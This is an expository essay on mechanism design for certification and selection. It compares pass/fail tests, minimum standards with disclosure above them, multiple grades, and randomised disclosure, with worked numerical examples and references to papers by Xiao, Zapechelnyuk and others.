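Organisations often use tests to decide who gets something that can't be divided, such as a university place, a research grant or a flat in public housing. In *Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms*, Augias and Perez-Richet (2023) asked how an organisation (the "principal") should select people for such rewards when applicants can invest in the characteristic it is looking for. They found that a single pass mark works best, even when the alternatives include lotteries that give better applicants better odds.

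Each applicant starts with a natural level θ of the characteristic, which only the applicant knows. The applicant can raise it to a final level t at a cost of

γ(t − θ)²/2,

where γ measures how expensive investment is. Staying at the natural level costs nothing. The principal sees t and admits the applicant with a probability it has fixed and announced in advance. Admission is worth 1 to every applicant. The principal gains t from each person it admits and nothing from the rest, so it would like to admit people above zero and turn away people below.

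Since the prize is worth 1, no applicant will raise their quality by more than √(2/γ). Under a pass mark, applicants already above it get in without effort. Those below it by at most √(2/γ) raise their quality exactly to the mark, and those further down stay where they are and fail.

Lotteries look attractive because a pass mark gives the first of these groups no reason to improve. If the odds of admission kept rising with t, strong applicants would have a reason to climb higher. But the principal would then have to reject some good applicants by chance, and the weaker chance of admission at the lower levels would draw fewer people up to them. Augias and Perez-Richet prove that these losses are at least as large as the gain under two assumptions:

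- The cost of investment is quadratic in the distance climbed.
- The density of natural levels never rises over the range that matters, which runs from −√(2/γ) to the top. The lower end is the lowest level from which anyone would climb to zero for a certain place.

Suppose natural levels run from −1 to 1, with a density that falls linearly to zero at 1, and γ is 8, so that nobody climbs more than 0.5. The best pass mark is then about 0.39. Applicants with natural levels from −0.11 to 0.39 climb to the mark, and the principal gains 0.139 per applicant. Now suppose the principal admits everyone who reaches 0.6 and half of those who reach 0.2 but not 0.6. Applicants with natural levels from about 0.25 upwards end at 0.6 or higher, including some who would have made no effort under the pass mark. But the principal gains only 0.110 per applicant, because it rejects half of the lower group, and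 those it admits from that group are worth less than applicants at the pass mark.

The proof uses the assumption that the density never rises in two places. It compares rules under which applicants invest from the same lowest natural level upwards. Among these rules, a plain pass mark leaves applicants best off. The assumption is first used to show that the principal's gain is a convex function of the schedule of applicants' payoffs. Mixing two schedules therefore never beats the better of them, so the proof can focus on a limited family of extreme schedules. The second use comes when the proof compares the pass mark with each of these schedules. The difference has one part proportional to the density and another proportional to the rate at which the density falls, and both favour the pass mark.

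The density assumption suits a selective university or a grant programme, where better applicants are scarcer and the principal wants people from the thin upper end. It suits a driving test less well if most learners are already near or above an acceptable level, because the density may then still be rising over part of the range. The theorem does not establish whether a pass mark is best in such cases. The cost assumption is harder to judge. It implies that an improvement of a given size costs the same from a low starting level as from a high one, which is doubtful for a skill that gets harder to improve with proficiency.

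Augias and Perez-Richet find that a pass mark also remains optimal if the number of places is limited or if the principal puts some weight on applicants' welfare. Either change can alter the best level for the mark.

### Why the principal might want to see less

A pass/fail rating can lead applicants to raise their quality above zero when full disclosure cannot. Suppose an admissions office cannot commit to a standard in advance and decides only after seeing the results. If it sees exact quality levels, it will admit anyone above zero, whatever it said before. Applicants know this, so those who improve stop at zero, where they are worth nothing to the university. In the numerical example, the office's gain per applicant falls from 0.139 to 0.083.

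If an outside examiner reports only whether an applicant has reached 0.39, the office has no such temptation. Everyone who fails has stayed at a natural level below −0.11, so the office wants to reject them, and it wants to accept those who pass. An applicant who climbed only to 0.1 would look the same as the other failures and be rejected too. Augias and Perez-Richet show that a principal who relies on information design in this way does as well as one who can commit to a selection rule.

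This argument for withholding detail has no equivalent in the model of market pay, where the certifier's problem is to motivate agents and competition sets what employers pay. The market also pays more for passing a harder test, because employers know that those who pass have higher quality, and this extra pay offsets part of the investment needed to meet the stricter standard. A university place is worth 1 however hard it was to get, so the pass mark has to be low enough that the place is still worth the investment. In the example, if investment becomes four times as costly, the best pass mark drops from 0.39 to 0.22. An applicant with a natural level of 0.2 then gains from the higher costs, because they need to improve by only 0.02 to pass.

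A falling density also has different implications in the two models. In Xiao's model, a density that falls throughout favours a standard low enough for everyone to meet, with exact reporting of quality above it. The difference comes from the agents who make no extra effort. In the selection model, a strong applicant who makes no effort still brings a high natural level to the university, and a rejected applicant does the university no harm. When all quality comes from effort, an able agent who has nothing to gain above the pass mark stops there, and employers lose the extra quality that agent could have produced.

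## The case for a minimum standard with disclosure above it

A certifier can keep a pass mark and still give its strongest agents a reason to exceed it by publishing exact quality for everyone who passes. In the previous section's group of four agents, average quality was only 0.40 under a pass/fail test at 0.4, because the agents of ability 0.8 and 1.0 stopped at the mark. If the certifier reports exact quality from 0.4 upwards, those two supply 0.8 and 1.0, and the average rises to 0.65. This is also higher than the 0.60 under full disclosure, because the weakest agent now supplies 0.4 instead of 0.2.

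For a certifier that cares only about average quality, lower censorship can always do at least as well as the other two ratings. Full disclosure is lower censorship with a standard of zero, and adding exact reporting above a pass mark never lowers any agent's quality, as the first section showed. A certifier that prefers a plain pass/fail test therefore needs some other reason, such as the expense of measuring quality exactly. Xiao leaves such expenses out of the model and notes that including them would favour coarser ratings.

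The difficulty with lower censorship is choosing the standard.

### A standard that everyone meets

Suppose ability is uniform between 0.2 and 1 and costs are quadratic. Under full disclosure, each agent supplies quality equal to their ability, so average quality is 0.60. The weakest agent, with ability 0.2, is willing to meet any standard up to 0.4. If the certifier sets the standard at 0.4 and discloses quality above it, every agent meets it. Agents with ability between 0.2 and 0.4, a quarter of the population, supply 0.4 instead of an average of 0.3. Everyone else supplies the same quality as before, so average quality rises to 0.625.

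The table compares several standards for this population. The last column is what agents keep on average, after costs, under lower censorship.

| Standard | Agents who give up | Average quality, pass/fail | Average quality, lower censorship | Pay kept after costs, lower censorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full disclosure) | 0% | – | 0.600 | 0.300 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0.300 | 0.606 | 0.299 |
| 0.4 | 0% | 0.400 | 0.625 | 0.293 |
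| 0.6 | 12.5% | 0.525 | 0.625 | 0.269 |
| 0.8 | 25% | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.235 |
| 1.0 | 37.5% | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.192 |
| 1.2 | 50% | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.140 |

The first section showed that a standard removes as much area from the curve of quality against ability as it adds. But the curve continues below the lowest ability any agent has. With a standard of 0.4, all the lost area lies between ability 0 and ability 0.2, where there are no agents. The certifier therefore gets the added area without causing any agent to give up.

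The standard raises agents' costs. Under full disclosure, the agent of ability 0.2 spends 0.1 to supply quality of 0.2 and keeps the other 0.1. With the standard at 0.4, the same agent earns 0.4 and spends all of it. Across the population, average spending rises by 0.032 and average quality by 0.025. No agent supplies less quality than before, but a certifier that counted agents' costs in full would not want the standard.

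A standard of 0.3 would also exclude nobody, but it would leave the least able agent with 0.075 after costs, so the certifier could get more quality by raising the standard slightly. Xiao shows that a certifier maximising average quality should always raise the standard at least to the point where the least able agent has nothing left after costs. In practice it would be sensible to stop slightly short of that point, as with the identical agents in the previous section.

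The gain from the free standard depends heavily on the lowest ability. With quadratic costs and a uniform density, the gain is the density times half the square of the lowest ability, as long as the most able agent is at least twice as able as the least able. Reducing the lowest ability from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts the gain from 0.025 to less than 0.006. If the lowest ability is 0.4, the certifier can set a standard of 0.8, and average quality rises from 0.70 to 0.83.

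If ability goes down to zero, any positive standard makes some agents give up, but the harm is usually small. Suppose that 1% of agents have abilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, while the other 99% are as before. A standard of 0.4 makes the 1% give up. They would have supplied an average quality of 0.1 each, so this reduces average quality by 0.001, while the gain from the rest is still almost 0.025. A school with a few students who cannot reach any useful standard may still want one, although it would need to think about what else to offer those students.

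To find this standard, a certifier needs to know how costs rise with quality and how able the weakest agents are. It doesn't need to know how many agents there are at each higher level of ability, though it would need more information to go beyond this standard.

### Raising the standard past the weakest agents

Once the standard is higher than the weakest agents will accept, the certifier loses some quality in order to gain some. Take a rise from 0.4 to 0.6 in the uniform example:

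- Agents with ability between 0.2 and 0.3 give up. They are 12.5% of the population and had each been supplying 0.4, so average quality falls by 0.05.
- Agents with ability between 0.3 and 0.4 go from 0.4 to 0.6, which adds 0.025.
- Agents with ability between 0.4 and 0.6 had been supplying quality equal to their ability. They also move up to 0.6, and this adds another 0.025.

The gains equal the loss. This is true for every standard from 0.4 to 1.0, because the density is flat, so each unit of area lost counts as much as each unit gained. Extra grades don't change the average either. With a pass at 0.4, a distinction at 1.0 and no detail in between, agents switch to the higher grade at ability 0.7, and the average is again 0.625.

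A certifier therefore cannot use average quality to choose a standard within that range, but it can use agents' costs. At a standard of 0.4, agents keep an average of 0.293 after costs. At a standard of 1.0 they keep 0.192, because more than a third of them supply nothing and the rest work harder than they would choose to. A certifier that gave any weight to agents' costs would pick 0.4, as would one that wanted as few agents as possible to fail.

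Lower censorship only ties with the best pass/fail test in the uniform example, but it beats both that test and full disclosure in the following example, where weaker agents are more common. If abilities still range from 0.2 to 1 but their density falls in a straight line to zero at the top, full disclosure gives an average quality of 0.467. The best pass/fail test has a standard of about 0.67, fails 31% of agents and gives 0.463. Lower censorship with a standard of 0.4 fails nobody and gives 0.513. Raising that standard to 0.6 would reduce the average to 0.493, because agents with abilities between 0.2 and 0.3 would give up, and there are too many of them. By Xiao's results, no deterministic rating beats 0.513 in this population.

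For other populations, a standard that some agents fail is better. In the group of four at the start of this section, a standard of 0.4 gives 0.65, and a standard of 1.6 gives 0.80, even though half the agents fail it. The next section gives the exact condition for the best standard.

Disclosure above the standard also protects the certifier if it sets the standard too low. Suppose the certifier in the uniform example means to set a standard of 1.0 but misjudges its agents and sets 0.6. Under pass/fail, the error lowers average quality from 0.625 to 0.525. Under lower censorship, average quality does not fall. Disclosure does not protect against a standard that is too high. At 1.6, three quarters of the agents give up under either rating, and average quality is 0.40.

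### Product certification

Zapechelnyuk arrived at a minimum standard with disclosure above it by studying product regulation, where this policy is usually called quality assurance. In Xiao's account of the model, the consumer buys if the price is below the value of an outside option, which is drawn at random from a power distribution. Under this assumption, a regulator who wants to maximize consumer surplus faces the same problem as a certifier who wants to maximize average quality.

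Quality assurance often bans the sale of products below the standard, rather than just withholding a grade. In the model, this ban has no effect, because buyers would pay nothing for an uncertified product anyway.

Zapechelnyuk shows that, under standard assumptions, simple rules such as quality assurance and pass/fail are optimal among deterministic ratings. A regulator could use any number of grades, report quality exactly over some ranges and not at all over others, and still do no better than with a single standard.

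Zapechelnyuk's conditions for the plain pass/fail rule are close to those in the previous section. The ability density must be single-peaked, and the spread of ability must be small enough that the least able producer is willing to supply the quality the most able would choose under full disclosure. With quadratic costs, this means the most able producer is at most twice as able as the least able. The best standard is then so high that no producer wants to exceed it.

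Xiao points out that the condition on the spread is restrictive when some agents have very low ability, because the highest ability would have to approach zero as the lowest does. The condition is also stronger than necessary. The uniform population from 0.2 to 1 fails it by a wide margin, since the most able agent is five times as able as the least able, yet a pass/fail test at 1.0 gives 0.625, the most any deterministic rating can achieve for that population. Pass/fail can therefore be among the best ratings for quite varied populations, though in this one it fails 37.5% of agents, while lower censorship need not fail any.

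### Choosing what to permit

Zapechelnyuk's proof relies on the link with delegation mentioned in the first section. Delegation, which Bengt Holmström studied in 1984, is difficult because the better-informed subordinate wants something slightly different from the superior.

In a simple example, a head office decides how much freedom to give a branch manager over the size of a project. The manager knows local demand θ, which is uniform between 0 and 1, and would choose a size equal to θ. Head office wants a size of θ + 0.1, and its loss is the square of the gap between the actual size and the size it wants. If it lets the manager choose freely, its loss is always 0.01. If it dictates a single size, its best choice is 0.6, and its average loss is 0.083 because the size doesn't vary with local demand.

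A floor does better than either. Suppose head office forbids projects smaller than 0.2. Managers facing demand below 0.2 build exactly 0.2, which is right on average though sometimes too large or too small, and other managers choose freely. The average loss falls to 0.0087. A higher floor would make too many of the projects at the floor larger than head office wants.

Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek worked out in 2008 when the best list of permitted actions has no gaps. *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022) applies their test to a regulator who wants quality a fixed distance from what the agent would choose. The test uses a quantity called the backward bias,

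T(θ) = G(θ)(q_θ − E[q*(z) | z ≤ θ]).

Here q_θ is the agent's own choice in state θ, q*(z) is what the superior would want in state z, and G(θ) is the probability that the state is θ or lower. The formula compares the agent's choice in one state with what the superior would want, on average, in that state and all lower ones. If T is strictly convex, the best list contains no action, a single action or one unbroken interval. In the head-office example,

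T(θ) = θ²/2 − 0.1θ,

which is strictly convex, so head office gains nothing from forbidding sizes in the middle of the range. T is also zero at θ = 0.2, the best floor.

The branch manager must build something for head office, but an agent can skip the certifier's test and supply nothing. If agents could not refuse, a certifier that cared about nothing but quality would permit only the highest possible quality. Because they can refuse, any restriction must leave them an option at least as good as supplying nothing.

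With that right of refusal included, the two problems match term by term.

| Certification | Delegation |
|---|---|
| The certifier writes a rating rule | The superior lists the permitted actions |
| The agent knows its ability and chooses quality | The subordinate knows the circumstances and chooses an action |
| The agent skips the test | The subordinate refuses every action on the list |
| Full disclosure | Full discretion |
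| Pass/fail test | A take-it-or-leave-it offer |
| Lower censorship | A floor on permitted actions |
| Letter grades | A short list of separate actions |

This translation helps because it reduces a huge variety of possible ratings to the question of which qualities to rule out. Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano, among others, had already described in work on delegation how people respond when some options are ruled out. Over any range of ability, agents either choose freely or all choose the same permitted level.

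Xiao gives an example with quadratic costs, abilities from 0 to 5 and standards at 2 and 4. The permitted qualities are 0, 2, and everything from 4 upwards. Agents with ability below 1 supply nothing, those between 1 and 3 supply 2, those between 3 and 4 supply 4, and those above 4 choose freely. An agent of ability 3 has a net payoff of 1.33 at either standard. Removing the qualities between 2 and 4 moves an agent of ability 2.5 down to 2 and one of ability 3.5 up to 4. Any such gap moves some agents down and others up, and the certifier gains if the upward moves outweigh the downward ones.

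A minimum standard rules out only the quality levels between zero and the standard. A take-it-or-leave-it offer also rules out every level above the standard. Agents who would have chosen one of those higher levels have no permitted level to move up to, so they all move down.

The same choice appears in the regulation of monopolies. Manuel Amador and Kyle Bagwell studied a regulator that can neither tax nor subsidise a firm with private information. The regulator can impose a price cap, which works like a floor on output because the firm sells more at a lower price. It can also set a single price that the firm must accept or shut down, which corresponds to a pass/fail test. Amador and Bagwell give conditions under which the cap is best. Xiao reads those conditions as ruling out a cap that drives some firms out of business, unless production has a fixed cost. On the same reading, they also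 rule out the single price, except in the trivial case where every firm accepts it.

When a certifier wants the highest average quality, Amador and Bagwell's conditions cover populations concentrated at the low end of ability, like the one with the falling density above. The best standard for these populations is one that everybody meets. Xiao's conditions also cover populations concentrated in the middle or at the top, where the best standard can make the weakest agents give up.

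## How the spread of ability decides between the ratings

If a certifier cares only about average quality, its choice among the three ratings depends on the shape of the ability density f. This is the first proposition in the September 2026 version of Xiao's paper. It assumes that f has a single peak, rises throughout or falls throughout.

- Lower censorship, with the right standard, gives at least as much average quality as any other deterministic rating.
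- If f rises throughout, a pass/fail test does equally well.
- If f falls throughout, the best standard is the highest one that the least able agent will meet, so everybody meets it.

Xiao's condition for a pass/fail test allows any spread of ability in which higher ability is always more common than lower ability, while Zapechelnyuk's earlier condition does not allow all of them.

### A small gap in the disclosed range

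As the previous section showed, ruling out a range of qualities leads some agents to choose lower quality and others to choose higher quality. Suppose costs are quadratic and the certifier, starting from full disclosure, reports any quality between 0.4 and 0.6 as 0.4. Agents with ability between 0.4 and 0.5 lower their quality to 0.4, and those with ability between 0.5 and 0.6 raise theirs to 0.6.

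On a graph of quality against ability, the loss and the gain are triangles, each with an area of 0.005. But the agents who supply less quality all have lower ability than those who supply more. If the density of ability falls over this range, the lower-ability group is larger and the gap lowers average quality. If the density rises, the gap raises it.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate when the density is a straight line with slope s. A gap of width g then changes average quality by

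s g³/24.

With a slope of −2, the loss from the gap between 0.4 and 0.6 is about 0.0007. Doubling the width of the gap multiplies the loss by eight. With other cost functions, the two areas are not triangles and the agent who is indifferent between the two ends may not be in the middle, but the areas are still equal.

The same argument appears in work on political bargaining. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020) studied a proposer, such as Congress, that offers a menu of policies to someone with a veto, such as a president. The president picks a policy from the menu or keeps the status quo, policy 0. Congress wants policy 1 and does not know the president's favourite policy. If the president's dislike of a policy grows with the square of its distance from that favourite, the president chooses from a menu exactly as an agent with quadratic costs chooses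 a quality.

Kartik and colleagues found that Congress should offer every policy between 0 and 1 if the density of the president's favourite policy falls over that range. If the density rises and Congress's loss is proportional to the distance from 1, it should offer only 1. This matches Xiao's result for falling and rising densities, except that Congress never wants a policy above 1, while a certifier that always wants more quality may set a standard higher than anything agents would supply under full disclosure.

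### Why one standard is enough

The triangles show whether a small gap helps, but a certifier could combine many gaps of different sizes. Xiao handles all the combinations at once with optimal control, a method for choosing a whole curve instead of a single number. For average quality, there is also a more elementary proof.

Let U(θ) stand for θq(θ) − c(q(θ)), which is the agent's payoff multiplied by ability. As the first section showed, U rises with ability at the rate q(θ). Average quality is therefore the integral of U′(θ)f(θ). If abilities run from 0 to 1, integration by parts gives

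average quality = f(1)U(1) − ∫₀¹ f′(θ)U(θ) dθ.

Where the density falls, f′ is negative, so average quality is higher when agents there have higher payoffs. Where the density rises, it is higher when they have lower payoffs. (The first term also makes a higher payoff for the most able agent desirable.)

If abilities start at zero and their density decreases throughout the range, no deterministic rating gives any agent a higher payoff than full disclosure does, so none gives higher average quality.

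Suppose the density of ability peaks in the middle. The certifier can replace any deterministic rating with lower censorship, choosing a standard that leaves the agent at the peak exactly as well off as before. Two standards may do this, and the certifier takes the higher one, which is at least the quality this agent would supply under full disclosure.

Agents below the peak do no better than before, because they could already copy the agent at the peak, and the new standard is no more attractive to them than that option was. Agents above the peak do no worse, because they can choose any quality from the new standard upwards, and they like the standard at least as much as any lower quality they have lost. Payoffs have therefore not risen where the density rises, and have not fallen where the density falls. By the formula, average quality has not gone down.

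If the density of ability rises across the whole scale, its peak is at the top. The new standard is then at least as high as the quality the most able agent would supply under full disclosure, so no agent wants to exceed it. A pass/fail test set at that standard therefore produces the same behaviour.

If the lowest ability is above zero, the formula also subtracts the density at the lowest ability times the least able agent's U. The certifier then gains by leaving that agent with nothing after costs. The standard that everybody meets, described in the previous section, does this.

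### How high to set the standard

For a single-peaked density, the certifier's problem is now down to choosing one number. It is convenient to work with the cutoff ability θ₀ instead of the standard q₀, since each determines the other through c(q₀) = θ₀q₀. Let θ₁ = c′(q₀) be the ability at which agents start to exceed the standard, and let q_d(θ) be the quality that an agent supplies under full disclosure. Average quality under lower censorship is

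V(θ₀) = q₀[F(θ₁) − F(θ₀)] + ∫ q_d(θ)f(θ) dθ,

where the integral runs from θ₁ to the highest ability.

Raising the cutoff θ₀ slightly has two effects on this average. Agents at the cutoff give up and supply nothing instead of q₀, which lowers the average by q₀f(θ₀) per unit increase in θ₀. Agents who bunch at the standard must supply more. Differentiating c(q₀) = θ₀q₀ shows that the standard rises at the rate q₀/(θ₁ − θ₀). The boundary θ₁ also moves, but this doesn't affect the average because the agent there supplies q₀ on either side of it.

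Let A(θ₀) be the average density over the bunching region,

A(θ₀) = [F(θ₁) − F(θ₀)]/(θ₁ − θ₀).

The gain from the agents who bunch is then q₀A(θ₀), and the net effect is

V′(θ₀) = q₀[A(θ₀) − f(θ₀)].

The certifier should raise the standard if the average density of abilities in the bunching region is higher than the density at the cutoff, and lower it if the average is lower. If θ₁ is higher than any agent's ability, the range between the highest ability and θ₁ counts towards the average with a density of zero.

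For example, ability may have a symmetric triangular density on [0, 1], which rises linearly from zero to 2 at ability 0.5 and falls back to zero at ability 1. With quadratic costs, the formula gives these figures under lower censorship.

| Standard | Density at the cutoff | Average density in the bunching region | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.511 |
| 0.6 | 1.20 | 1.67 | 0.535 |
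| 0.773 | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.550 |
| 0.8 | 1.60 | 1.50 | 0.549 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.500 |

Xiao shows that V has a single peak whenever f does. A certifier that adjusts the standard in small steps therefore won't get stuck at a level that is better than nearby levels but worse than a distant one.

The best bunching region also includes the most common ability, unless that is the lowest ability. If the whole region lay below that ability, the density at the cutoff would be lower than the average across the region, and the certifier should raise the standard. If the whole region lay above it, the certifier should lower the standard. With quadratic costs, the best standard is therefore between the most common ability and twice that ability, which in the example means between 0.5 and 1.

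A certifier could use a version of this condition without knowing anyone's ability. If the certifier raises the standard by 1%, each agent who stays bunched at the standard supplies 1% more quality, while each agent who gives up reduces total quality by the full standard. The increase is therefore worthwhile if the number who give up is less than 1% of the number who bunch. This holds for every cost function in the model.

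At a standard of 0.8 in the triangular example, 60% of agents bunch at the standard, 8% exceed it and 32% give up. Raising the standard by 1% would make another 0.64% of the population give up. That is more than 1% of the agents who bunch (0.6% of the population), so the increase isn't worthwhile under lower censorship.

But the increase is worthwhile if the certifier runs a pass/fail test at the same standard. All 68% who pass are then at the pass mark, so the certifier can lose up to 0.68% without being worse off. The rule for a pass/fail test is again the monopolist's pricing condition. The best standard for a test is never lower than the best standard for lower censorship, because a stricter test also raises the quality of agents who would exceed the standard under lower censorship.

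A school could count the students just above its pass mark, but it would still have to wait a long time to learn how many students a stricter mark drives away.

### Four ability densities

The table compares the ratings for four densities of ability on [0, 1], all with quadratic costs. A linearly decreasing density could describe a field where talent is scarce, and a linearly increasing one could describe a group that has already passed a selective entrance exam.

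| Density | Full disclosure | Best pass/fail test | Standard for the test | Share who fail the test | Best lower censorship | Standard for lower censorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising, f = 2θ | 0.667 | 0.770 | 1.155 | 33% | 0.770 | 1.155 |
| Flat, f = 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 50% | 0.500 | Any from 0 to 1 |
| Falling, f = 2(1 − θ) | 0.333 | 0.296 | 0.667 | 56% | 0.333 | 0 |
| Symmetric triangular | 0.500 | 0.544 | 0.816 | 33% | 0.550 | 0.773 |

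When the density of ability is rising, the share of agents with ability above x is 1 − x², so a test with cutoff x gives an average quality of 2x(1 − x²). This is largest, at 0.770, when x = 1/√3, or 0.577. The standard is then 1.155, twice the cutoff, and a third of agents fail. No agent wants to exceed this standard, so disclosing exact scores above it would add nothing. If the certifier were limited to a standard of 1.0, as Congress is in the bargaining model, average quality would be only 0.750.

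With a **flat density**, gains and losses cancel under lower censorship, as in the previous section's uniform example. Here they cancel for every standard from 0 to 1. The best pass/fail test also reaches 0.5, but half the agents give up.

When the density of ability is falling, the best test has a cutoff of one third and gives an average of 8/27, which is 11% less than full disclosure. Disclosing exact quality above the same standard of 0.667 would raise the average to 0.309, still below the 0.333 from full disclosure, because over half the agents would still give up. But by the s g³/24 formula, a standard of 0.2 lowers the average by less than 0.001.

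The **triangular density** is the only one of the four for which lower censorship beats both alternatives. About 30% of agents give up, 60% bunch at 0.773, and 10% exceed it. Lower censorship beats the best test by only about 0.006 and full disclosure by 0.050, so most of the improvement over full disclosure comes from having a standard, and exact scores above it add little. A certifier that found exact scores expensive could reasonably use the test instead.

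The triangular density roughly approximates the bell-shaped distributions that people often assume for ability. The results change gradually as its peak moves. With the peak at 0.25, the best standard under lower censorship is 0.44, and average quality is 0.433, compared with 0.395 under the best pass/fail test and 0.417 under full disclosure. With the peak at 0.75, the best standard is 1.0. Nobody wants to exceed it, so lower censorship and the pass/fail test both give an average quality of 0.667.

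For this family of densities, the test matches lower censorship whenever the peak is at 0.75 or higher. A pass/fail test can be among the best ratings even if the density does not rise all the way to the top, as long as high ability is common enough. In the 2024 version of the paper, Xiao gives the exact condition for a certifier that maximises average quality. The condition also allows small irregularities in the density, so a minor second peak does not necessarily require a second standard.

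Xiao's proposition assumes that the lowest ability is above zero. The four densities all start at zero, so they are limiting cases, but the difference is small. If the falling density starts at 0.05 instead, the certifier can set a standard of 0.1 that everyone meets, which raises average quality from 0.367 to 0.369.

For rising densities, even the standard can stay the same. Xiao works through densities proportional to θ^(a−1), where a larger a means that more agents are near the top. If a is at least 1 and the lowest ability is below one half, the best cutoff is

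θ₀ = (1 + a)^(−1/a),

whatever the lowest ability is. The rising density in the table has a = 2, and the formula gives its cutoff of 0.577. At a = 10, with abilities starting from zero, the standard is 1.57 and only 9% of agents fail. Average quality is then 1.43 under the test and 0.91 under full disclosure. As a grows further, nearly everyone has ability close to 1, and the test approaches the doubling of quality that it achieves with identical agents.

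### When the population becomes less able

The best standard falls from 1.155 for the rising density, which has the most able population, to 0.773 for the triangular density and 0 for the falling density, which has the least able. *The comparative statics of persuasion* shows that this pattern is general in Zapechelnyuk's model of product certification. If the density of producers' ability is single-peaked, the best rating becomes more informative when quality costs more to produce. In that model, a more informative rating is one that leaves every type of producer at least as well off.

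"Costlier" here means that, for any two ability levels, the higher one becomes rarer relative to the lower one, or at least no more common. The flat and triangular densities cannot be ranked this way, because under the triangular density middle ability levels are more common than those at either end.

A strict standard works well only if enough agents can meet it. When fewer can, the certifier loses more from those who give up, so it does better with detailed scores, which give credit for smaller achievements. Kartik and colleagues found a similar pattern when a proposer offers a president a range of policies from some minimum upwards. The proposer should offer a wider range when the president is more likely to be hostile, because the risk of a veto is greater.

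For a school, this would mean that a weaker intake calls for a lower standard, with exact reporting above it. But not every fall in average ability calls for a lower standard. For example, if the ability of the least able students drops from 0.2 to 0.1 while the density still rises over most of the range, the average falls but the best cutoff under the power formula above stays the same.

### Reading the density from scores

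Nobody observes ability directly. Under full disclosure with quadratic costs, scores have the same distribution as abilities, so a certifier could infer the density of ability from a year of exact results. With steeper costs, the two distributions differ, and the shape of the score distribution can be misleading.

Suppose that the cost function is q³/3, so an agent of ability θ supplies quality √θ under full disclosure. If the ability density is 2(1 − θ), full disclosure is the best deterministic rating, because abilities start at zero and their density falls throughout. But the density of scores is 4q(1 − q²), which rises to a peak at q = 0.58 before falling. A school that treated these scores as abilities would wrongly conclude that it should set a standard well above zero.

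An existing standard makes the problem worse, because scores then show how many agents give up and how many bunch at the standard, but not how ability varies within either group. Under a pass/fail test, the certifier sees only how many agents pass and how many fail. A certifier that has always used such a test would need another source of information about ability to know whether to switch.

### Scales with several grades

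A letter-grade scale without exact scores leaves a series of gaps, so the triangle argument applies to each grade. Where the density falls, every gap lowers average quality, but narrow gaps lower it only slightly. If the density is a straight line, dividing a range into n equal bands reduces the loss to 1/n² of the loss from a single gap. With the falling density in the table, average quality is 0.250 with one grade at 1.0, 0.330 with five equally spaced grades, 0.3325 with ten, and 0.3333 with exact scores. A school with such a population would therefore gain very little by replacing ten grades with exact scores.

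When the density rises with ability, extra grades lower average quality. With the rising density in the table, a single standard of 1.0 gives an average quality of 0.750. If the certifier adds a lower grade at 0.5, the average drops to 0.688 because some agents who would have met the 1.0 standard settle for the easier grade. The agents who previously gave up supply more, but there are too few of them to make up the difference.

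Several grades become useful when ability clusters around more than one level. In the 2024 version, Xiao shows that if the density of ability has n peaks, the best deterministic rating needs at most n minimum standards. If the lowest peak is not at the bottom of the ability range, one of these standards must separate passing from failing. With two peaks, the best scale can be a high pass, a low pass and a fail. Xiao cites squadrons at the United States Air Force Academy as a real population with two peaks.

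Suppose 60% of agents have ability very close to 0.3 and the other 40% have ability very close to 1. With quadratic costs, the main choices are approximately as follows.

| Rating | Quality of the weaker group | Quality of the stronger group | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| Standard of 0.6, exact scores above it | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| Pass/fail test at 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
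| Low pass at 0.6, high pass at 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.92 |

The two-grade scale does best, even though the low pass makes the stronger agents harder to motivate. They will produce quality of up to 2.0 if the only alternative to the high pass is failing, but no more than 1.4 if they can take the low pass and keep 0.42 after costs. The low pass therefore adds 0.6 in quality for each weaker agent and removes 0.6 for each stronger one, which raises the total here because weaker agents are the majority. If stronger agents were the majority, the certifier would get more quality by dropping the low pass and letting the weaker agents fail.

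In other models, too, the number of grades depends on the distribution of ability. Rodina and Farragut (2020), in *Inducing Effort Through Grades*, studied how a principal can use deterministic grades to encourage investment in productivity. According to Xiao, they found that the best scheme combines a failing grade with exact disclosure if the density falls steeply enough, and uses only two or three grades if it rises steeply enough. Goel (2022), in *Optimal grading contests*, found that even when agents compete for rank, the choice between a full ranking and a scale of at most three grades can depend on the distribution.

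A short scale can also be best for a reason unrelated to the density's peaks. In *Labels*, Whitmeyer (2026) considered agents whose costly actions serve only to prove a quality they already have. The designer therefore wants labels that help the people who use them make good decisions without making agents spend too much. Each new distinction gives agents something else to strive for, and everyone above it must do enough that those below won't imitate them.

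In this setting, merging a small group at the bottom is always better than certifying everyone exactly. Suppose qualities are spread evenly from 1 to 2, the cost of an action is inversely proportional to quality, and an agent's reward equals the quality others expect. If the designer merges the bottom tenth into one label, total spending on actions falls by almost 9%. Users lose only the ability to tell apart agents with qualities from 1.0 to 1.1. Whitmeyer also shows that if sufficiently fine distinctions cost more than they are worth, the best scale has a finite number of labels.

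Whitmeyer's designer gives agents at the bottom the same grade to save them effort, while Xiao's certifier sets a minimum standard to get more effort out of them. Both may use a failing grade below a cutoff and exact scores above it. But the best cutoff depends on the purpose, because a certifier that values what agents produce should not count all their effort as waste.

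## The case for ratings that use chance

Under a deterministic rating, employers can work out the quality behind every result, so each agent earns exactly what that quality is worth. A certifier can change this by randomly choosing some of the agents who meet the standard, publishing their exact quality, and reporting only "pass" for the rest. Agents of different quality then get the same "pass", and employers pay each of them what the group's average quality is worth. The weaker ones earn more than their own quality is worth and the stronger ones earn less.

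Random disclosure is useful only if the odds of publishing an agent's exact quality depend on that quality. Suppose four equally large groups of agents supply qualities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the certifier publishes exact quality much less often for the two middle groups than for the other two. The average quality of agents who receive only a pass is then 0.5.

| Quality | Chance that exact quality is published | Expected pay |
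|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90% | 0.23 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 20% | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 0.77 |

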